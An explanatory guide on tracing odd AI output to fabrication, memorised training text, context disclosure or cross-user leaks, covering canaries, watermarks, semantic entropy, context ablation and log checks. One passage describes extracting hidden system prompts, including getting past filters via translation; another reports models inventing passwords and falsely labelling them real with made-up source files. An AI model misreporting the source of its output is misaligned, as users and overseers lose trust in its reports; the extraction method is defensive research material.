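Newer texts that the model can't have seen don't work as a comparison group because they differ from older texts in topic and style. The owner could instead compare texts from just before and just after the training cutoff, which are more alike. But this works only for texts from that short period, and the official cutoff may be inaccurate. The developer may also have collected that source a year before the cutoff, in which case the model saw neither group.

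A third approach is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to a published text and to its unpublished drafts. This can mislead, because people write about the published text but not the drafts. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles use that name.

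The OLMo experiment gives this argument some support. Banaei and colleagues found that the model also assigned a higher probability to scientific papers they had kept out of training, apparently because it had trained on similar papers. This side effect (0.042 on their scale) was larger than the effect of training on a paper itself (0.023). Without matched papers for comparison, an author could easily take a high probability as evidence that a model had trained on a particular article, when it may only have trained on others in the same field.

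Researchers could measure false positives for OLMo because its training data and recipe are public. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference when this information is public, and as a way to pick out candidates for a closer check, but they object to using it as proof that a commercial model was trained on a given text.

They accept other evidence instead, such as a random canary. This evidence is sound because the k/N limit on false positives holds without any knowledge of the training data, provided that the canary was chosen at random and publishing it didn't affect anything else the model read. A string hidden in a web page's code, where only automated crawlers are likely to read it, should meet the second condition.

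A watermark works in a similar way. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then writes the text with slightly more green tokens than usual. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a passage would have about 9 green tokens by chance but has 28, which has a probability of about 7 in 10¹⁴. A model trained on enough watermarked text learns a slight preference for green tokens, which the owner can detect even when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark.

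The remaining kind is verbatim extraction. If a short prompt has a huge number of equally plausible continuations, a model is very unlikely to write one particular long text by chance. The false-positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. This estimate is informal because nobody can count the continuations and they are never exactly equally likely. For a long and unusual passage, the imprecision hardly matters because there are so many plausible continuations.

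The matched-control test by Cooper and colleagues faces the same objection, since newer Wikipedia articles do not match older ones perfectly. Cooper and colleagues concede that researchers can only do their best to match the two. Imperfect controls could easily invalidate a result that rests on a small difference in probability, but they would be much less likely to explain why a model recited half a page.

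### Completing text removed from training

Even verbatim reproduction doesn't always show that a model saw the exact passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) by removing text from the training data and retraining from scratch.

Researchers first trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on educational web pages and found about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens that it could complete exactly when given the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model on what was left. The new model could still complete about 40% of the passages.

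Most of this text was far from unique. One passage, from a website about surnames, contained questions about the origin of "the Irish McSweeney family" and then about its crest and coat of arms. The same site has nearly identical text about other families, so a model that has learned the template can reproduce the passage by copying the surname from the prompt. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the procedure on an OLMo model and found that much of the memorised text was software licences and other boilerplate.

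Liu and colleagues took a random sample of the deleted passages that the new model could still complete, looked for close variants, and found some for every passage. They then used a much stricter filter, which deleted any text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages. This removed about 31% of the training data, and the share of passages the model could complete fell to about 1%. Most of those followed predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

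In a second experiment, the researchers trained models to complete a chosen text. They took recent texts, including a newspaper article and a blog post, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. They replaced tokens at regular intervals with random ones in some copies and randomly changed the case of letters in others. No copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. After brief fine-tuning on such copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could write out one of the originals, because different copies preserved different parts of it.

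These results make a model's reproduction of a text weaker evidence that the text was in its training data. Zhang and colleagues think the relevant comparison is with a model trained on everything except the text in question, and the retrained models come close to that. A model could clearly complete a common template exactly without having trained on that text. The 40% figure covers only passages that the first model had already completed, and the continuations were 25 tokens long, half the usual minimum, so it is not a general false-positive rate.

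The remaining disagreement is mostly about definitions. Liu and colleagues argue that no single length of overlap can define what was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that training on a near-duplicate of a text is effectively training on the text itself, so they count near-duplicates as training data from the start. Both groups agree that the content came from the model's training data, unless the text was simple enough to predict.

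Whether a model learned a private letter from the original or from other texts matters most when someone wants the letter removed. If other people have quoted or forwarded it, deleting the original may not stop the model from reciting it. The source matters much less for deciding whether the letter is real, because although a model can fill in a familiar template, it can't work out a stranger's random account number from similar letters.

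## Testing for leaked context and other users' data

A search of the training data can't detect text that came from the context window or from another customer's session. A tester checks for these sources by changing the request or the text sent with it and comparing the replies.

### Running the same request again

The easiest test is to send the same request many times. If message -3 is a letter from a dentist in the first run, a complaint about a parcel in the second and a recipe in the third, the model is probably making up a new message each time.

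Each run needs a new chat. If the tester repeats the request in the same chat, the model can copy its first reply from the context window, and the tester may mistake the copy for confirmation.

Semantic entropy turns this test into a number. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. The method has three steps:

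1. The model answers the same question ten times.
2. Another language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
3. The tester calculates the entropy from p₁, p₂ and so on, the share of answers in each group:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the result is 0. If seven agree, two give another answer and one gives a third, it is about 0.80. Ten different answers give ln 10, or about 2.30.

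This version needs only the model's replies, and it performed about as well as a version that also uses the model's probabilities. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one 79% of the time. For an older measure, which treats different wordings as different answers, the figure was 69%.

Those figures come from long-superseded open models, and they measure how well entropy predicts whether an answer is true, not where it came from. The score is also of little use for whole letters, because no two letters mean exactly the same thing. It makes more sense to compare letters part by part, much as Farquhar and colleagues did when they split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 separate claims. If ten letters all greet "Dr. Nicholls" but each discusses a different study, the name probably comes from something that stays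 the same between runs, such as saved memory, while the model invents the rest.

### When repetition misleads

Models sometimes repeat invented text unchanged, so a tester can't assume that text is real because it appears in every run. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) took 500 prompts that had led models to recommend software packages that don't exist, and ran each prompt ten more times. The models repeated 43% of the invented names in all ten runs and never repeated 39% of them.

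Package names are short and follow conventions, so a model can often guess one from the programming task. Writing a letter involves many more choices, so a long passage that recurs word for word is much better evidence of a fixed source than a recurring package name.

Different models can also invent the same name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models from four companies, and all five invented the same 104 names. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the study can't show how often a name recurs when one model is given the same prompt repeatedly.

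Churilov also had to consider when each package existed. Somebody may register an invented name after a model produces it, as happened to about 1% of the names within six months. At least 23 of the suggested names had once belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed, so a model may have learned some of these names from real packages. Similarly, when a strange reply names a company, the tester needs to find out whether it existed when the reply arrived.

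Semantic entropy fails to detect errors that a model repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues collected errors that appeared in a model's most probable answer and in all of 15 further samples. On these, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.36 to 0.54, no better than guessing, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Larger models made fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the repeated ones. In an example from *Semantic Energy* (2025), a model returns the same wrong answer five times, so the entropy is zero, as it would be for five correct answers.

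A second model can help here, despite the 104 shared names. One Qwen model consistently repeated an error on some questions, and a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of those questions.

Temperature also affects how much the replies vary. In tests on Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found more high-certainty hallucinations at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. People who use a chat site usually can't see the temperature, so they don't know how much variation to expect.

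The other is the text that comes before a claim. In the single-author preprint *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared the first false claim in a series with the false claims immediately after it. In four small Qwen models, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for the later claims. This suggests that once a model has invented a taxpayer, the details of her tax return will vary less. A tester who keeps the first half of a letter and regenerates only the second half may therefore see misleading agreement.

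Low entropy can also mean that the model is correctly declining to answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that replies such as "I don't know" have entropy as low as that of confident correct answers, and that confidently invented answers can also have low entropy. Testers therefore have to read the replies as well as measure their entropy.

A real leak can look like invented data, since the tester may see a misrouted response only once. However, a wrong cache entry can return the same text from another user every time until it expires.

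| Origin | Likely result of 20 new chats |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Mostly different messages, though names and other short items may recur |
| Memorised text | The same wording in some or all of the runs |
| Context disclosure | The same facts or wording for as long as the context stays the same |
| Cross-user leak | Usually no further sign of the text, unless it is in a cache |

If a model keeps returning the same long passage word for word, the passage is unlikely to be a fabrication, but it could have any of the other three origins. Changing the context can help distinguish between them.

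### Changing the context

If a passage in a reply depends on something in the context window, changing or removing that text should change the reply. Users can switch off saved memory, disconnect their files and clear their standing instructions. Developers can also change their own system prompt, as the blogger who sent three hyphens to Claude did.

Replacing a fact is usually more informative than deleting it. Suppose a user's saved memory includes a job in Leeds, and Leeds keeps appearing in strange letters. If the user changes the entry to Truro and Truro starts to appear in the letters, saved memory is almost certainly the source. Leeds disappearing after the user deletes the entry would be weaker evidence, because the model may be writing fewer letters about work.

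The replies vary anyway, so the tester needs several runs before and after the change. Suppose Leeds appears in 6 of 10 letters with memory on and in none of 10 with it off. If memory made no difference, the chance that all six would fall in the first group is

C(10, 6) ÷ C(20, 6) = 210 ÷ 38,760 ≈ 0.5%

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k letters from n. If Leeds had appeared in only one letter, it would have had a 50% chance of being in the first group, so its absence from the second would mean almost nothing.

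Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, automated this kind of test. Their program splits the context into sentences, deletes a random selection and calculates the probability that the model would still write the same reply. It repeats this with other selections. Let vᵢ be 1 if sentence i is still there and 0 if it isn't, and let f be the probability of the reply. The program then looks for weights w that fit

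ln[f ÷ (1 − f)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

A sentence with a large positive weight made the reply more likely. The program pushes most weights to zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

In one example with 98 sentences, 32 rounds of deletion were enough. Trying every combination would have taken 2⁹⁸ rounds, or about 3 × 10²⁹. *SelfCite* (2025), which turns these weights into citations, notes that this is infeasible for a long context. Deleting one sentence at a time would take only 98 rounds but can miss a source. If the user's name is in both saved memory and an uploaded letter, deleting just one of them may not change the answer, because the model can still read the name in the other.

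The weights show which sentences led the model to write something, and these may differ from the sentences that support it. An uploaded tax form might confirm every figure in a reply even though the model took the figures from saved memory. The program can also test a single phrase, which helps when only part of the output draws on the context. In a letter to "Dr. Nicholls", the greeting might depend heavily on one memory entry while the rest of the letter depends on nothing in the context.

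If no sentence has much effect, the text probably came from the model's weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that knowledge from pre-training shouldn't be attributed to the context. An invention with no basis in the context shouldn't be either, so the test can't separate memorised text from fabrication. The test also requires the reply's probability, which chat sites don't normally show. Testers also can't delete text they don't control, such as the operator's system prompt or a stranger's file the software fetched by mistake.

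### Agreement between different prompts

A model that appears to reveal its system prompt may be making one up. Outsiders can't delete the operator's prompt to test this, but they can check whether separate attempts to recover it agree.

In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tried to extract hidden prompts, which they already knew, from 11 models. They asked for each prompt with up to 105 differently worded requests, each in a new session. They then trained a small language model on 16,000 of the results to estimate how much of the real prompt each attempt contained by comparing it with the other attempts. If the attempts agree, the text is less likely to be invented.

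A guess counted as correct if it contained at least 90% of the real prompt's tokens in the right order. Among guesses with an estimated confidence of at least 90%, more than 90% were correct for every model in the main comparison except Alpaca-7B, where 80% were.

That accuracy depends on how many attempts succeed. In these experiments, the method recovered between 68% and 95% of the prompts, depending on the model. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the estimate assigns high confidence to 90% of correct guesses and 10% of invented ones. If 86% of all guesses are correct, about 98% of the high-confidence guesses will be correct. If only 10% of all guesses are correct, 50% of the high-confidence ones will be. If a service has no system prompt, every high-confidence guess will be wrong.

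The researchers also tried to extract Claude 3 Sonnet's system prompt, because a version of it was public. To get past filters, they asked for the text in other languages and translated it back into English. The extracted texts agreed with one another and closely matched the public version, but they lacked three of its sentences and had one extra. Zhang and colleagues think Anthropic may have changed the prompt in the days between the two versions.

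That is plausible, particularly for the extra sentence about not opening links, because a model would be unlikely to invent it in several languages. But the three missing sentences all deal with controversial views or stereotypes, and the model may have left them out every time, which comparing its attempts would not reveal.

A user can apply the same idea to message -3 by asking for "the third message from the end" or "what I wrote earlier" in new chats. If differently worded requests all return the same long letter, it probably has a fixed source, which could be the context window or the model's weights. A newer model may have been trained on a system prompt that has been public for a year, and could then recite it on a service that doesn't use it.

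### Planting a canary in another account

To test for leaks between accounts, someone can open two of their own, put a unique string (a canary) in the first, and look for it in the second. Twenty random lowercase letters make a good canary because there are 26²⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁸, possibilities, so a model is very unlikely to produce the same string by chance. Using a random number generator is safer than asking a model for the letters, because the model may be likely to write the same string again.

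It helps to put a different canary in each place that could leak, such as a chat message, a saved memory and an uploaded file, because the one that turns up shows which part of the system is faulty. The two accounts should use separate browsers and belong to separate workspaces, because some products deliberately share files within a workspace.

A model may read a leaked document without quoting the random letters planted in it as a canary, so the tester should also ask a question whose answer is the canary. For example, the first account could upload a manual for an imaginary Tarnwick boiler, with the canary as its reset code. The second account then asks for the reset code of a Tarnwick boiler. If the reply contains the canary, the search has retrieved the first account's data for the second. If it contains a different code, the model probably made it up.

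An exact match with the canary practically rules out fabrication. It also rules out memorised text if the model finished training before the tester created the canary. If the canary first appears months later, after an update, the company may have trained the new model on the first account's chats.

Finding no canary is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose a fault delivers someone else's text in one of every 10,000 requests. On a private server with only two accounts, about 30,000 requests from the second account would give a 95% chance of seeing text from the first. On a public service where the text could come from any of 1,000 accounts, the same chance of seeing the first account's text would take about 30 million requests. The method therefore suits companies testing their own systems, or anyone running software such as Open WebUI, better than it suits ChatGPT customers. It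 works best on faults that a tester can target, such as a document search that ignores who owns the files.

### What only the operator can check

The company that runs a service may have records of the original request, in which case it doesn't have to reproduce the fault. The most important records are the full text that went into the model, the text the model produced, and the text the user received.

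| Where the passage appears | Most likely origin |
|---|---|
| In the model's input, from the user's own data or the system prompt | Context disclosure |
| In the model's input, from another customer's data | Cross-user leak |
| In the model's output but not in its input | Fabrication or memorised text |
| Only in what the user received | A misrouted response or a wrong cache entry |

The vLLM flaw that could mix up users in a batch is an exception to the third row, because the log might show the right input even though the calculation had used another user's. The operator can check for this by comparing the passage with the other requests in the same batch and rerunning the logged input on an isolated machine.

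For the last row, cache records should show who created the entry and which key the software used to find it. Retrieval records can show which files a search returned and whether the user had permission to read them.

The operator can also search all its logs for the passage. hCaptcha suggests that companies probably store either users' prompts or hashes of them. Hashes protect customers' privacy but match only identical text, so the hash of a whole prompt won't match one sentence quoted from it. An operator could instead hash every eight consecutive words. A 60-word passage would then give 53 hashes to look up, and one altered word would change at most eight of them.

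The search should cover replies and files as well as prompts, because the stray text may be an answer that the model wrote for someone else. A match should include the unusual details. Customers of a large service will have asked almost every ordinary tax question, so a similar question is weak evidence of a leak, but the same question with the same name and figures, sent a second earlier, is very strong evidence.

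A search that finds nothing is evidence against a leak only if the logs are complete. Companies delete logs after a time, and some promise business customers not to keep their prompts. When a product uses another company's model, each company may hold only part of the record.

Asking the model where the text came from can't replace these records. *When AI memory, simulation and provenance collide* (Arjun, 2026) describes a test of AI Fiesta, an app that offers several models. One reply included true details of Arjun's career from the account's memory. The models also produced realistic server addresses and passwords for Zscaler, a security company where Arjun had worked, although Arjun had never supplied that information.

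When Arjun asked where the data came from, one reply labelled several items "REAL" and named the files that supposedly contained them. Another model labelled the same kinds of data synthetic. When asked for the full contents of the files, the app finally replied that the data were simulated and that the files didn't exist in its context. Nobody has independently checked this account, but it shows how a model could invent both secret data and the files they supposedly came from.

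Arjun argues that the software should attach a source record to each reply, listing the document's identifier, the retrieval time, the user's permission and any tools that ran. Simulated data should carry a permanent label. The model must not be able to write or change the record or the label. The record would show that a file reached the context window, but not that the model used it. If the record listed no retrieved file, a claim that a password came from "the knowledge base" would be false.

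### A stranger's tax question

Suppose a user opens a new chat, asks for the message at index -3 and receives a question from a named woman about whether she can deduct the cost of her home office. The user has never heard of her. The tests work best in this order, because a later one can destroy the evidence for an earlier one:

1. Save the reply exactly as it arrived, with the time, the time zone and the name of the model. An API normally returns a request ID with each reply, and on a chat site the address of the conversation may identify it. Don't create a public link to the chat.
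2. Send the same request in 20 new chats without changing any settings.
3. In further new chats, ask for message -4, for message 1 and for the message at index "plonk".
4. Look for the woman's name in saved memory, standing instructions and connected files. Then switch these off, without deleting them, and repeat the request.
5. Search the web for a distinctive phrase from the question, but leave out her name and any personal numbers.
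6. Report the reply to the company's security team, and send the saved text only through a private channel. Don't contact the woman or post her details.

Asking for message 1 is a control. In a chat with one message, that message is the user's own request, so a model that is reading the conversation should quote it back. Asking for message "plonk" tests whether the model needs a real index. No list has a position called "plonk", so if the model returns another detailed question that appears to come from a stranger, it can evidently produce such text without looking anything up.

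The most worrying result would be a pattern that resembles a real list, where -3 always returns the same tax question, -4 returns what seems to be the message before it, and "plonk" returns an error. A product with a tool for fetching stored messages could behave this way. The user should then stop and report it, because asking for -5 and -6 might expose more of the woman's private conversation.

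| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New chats return different strangers with different questions | Fabrication | The first reply could still be a one-off leak |
| "Plonk" returns an equally detailed message | Fabrication | The same |
| -3 and -4 return fixed, connected messages and "plonk" an error | A lookup of stored messages | Whose messages they are |
| The name is in saved memory and disappears when memory is off | Context disclosure of the name | Whether the model invented the question |
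| The exact question is on an old web page | Memorised text or a web search during the chat | Which of the two, unless the chat shows a search |
| The text never returns, and neither memory nor the web contains it | No particular origin | Fabrication, memorised text or a cross-user leak |

An outsider who sees no similar message in new chats can't tell whether the first one was leaked or invented. If the model invents a message in 5% of chats, 20 new chats will still produce no invented messages 36% of the time, so not seeing another one doesn't point to a leak. It doesn't point to fabrication either, because a misrouted reply might never recur.

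Finding a real woman with the same name wouldn't show that the details were leaked either, since models often give invented people common names. If the user wrote to her, they might tell her about a leak that never happened, or send her the tax details of another woman with the same name. The company can compare the details with its records without involving her.

The user should report the reply promptly even if the tests are inconclusive, because the company may delete the logs and a real fault may still be exposing other people's messages. If the company says only that it couldn't reproduce the reply, the user still doesn't know whether the data was leaked or invented. A statement that the company checked the logged input, output and cache records for that request is much better evidence, although the user still has to trust the company.
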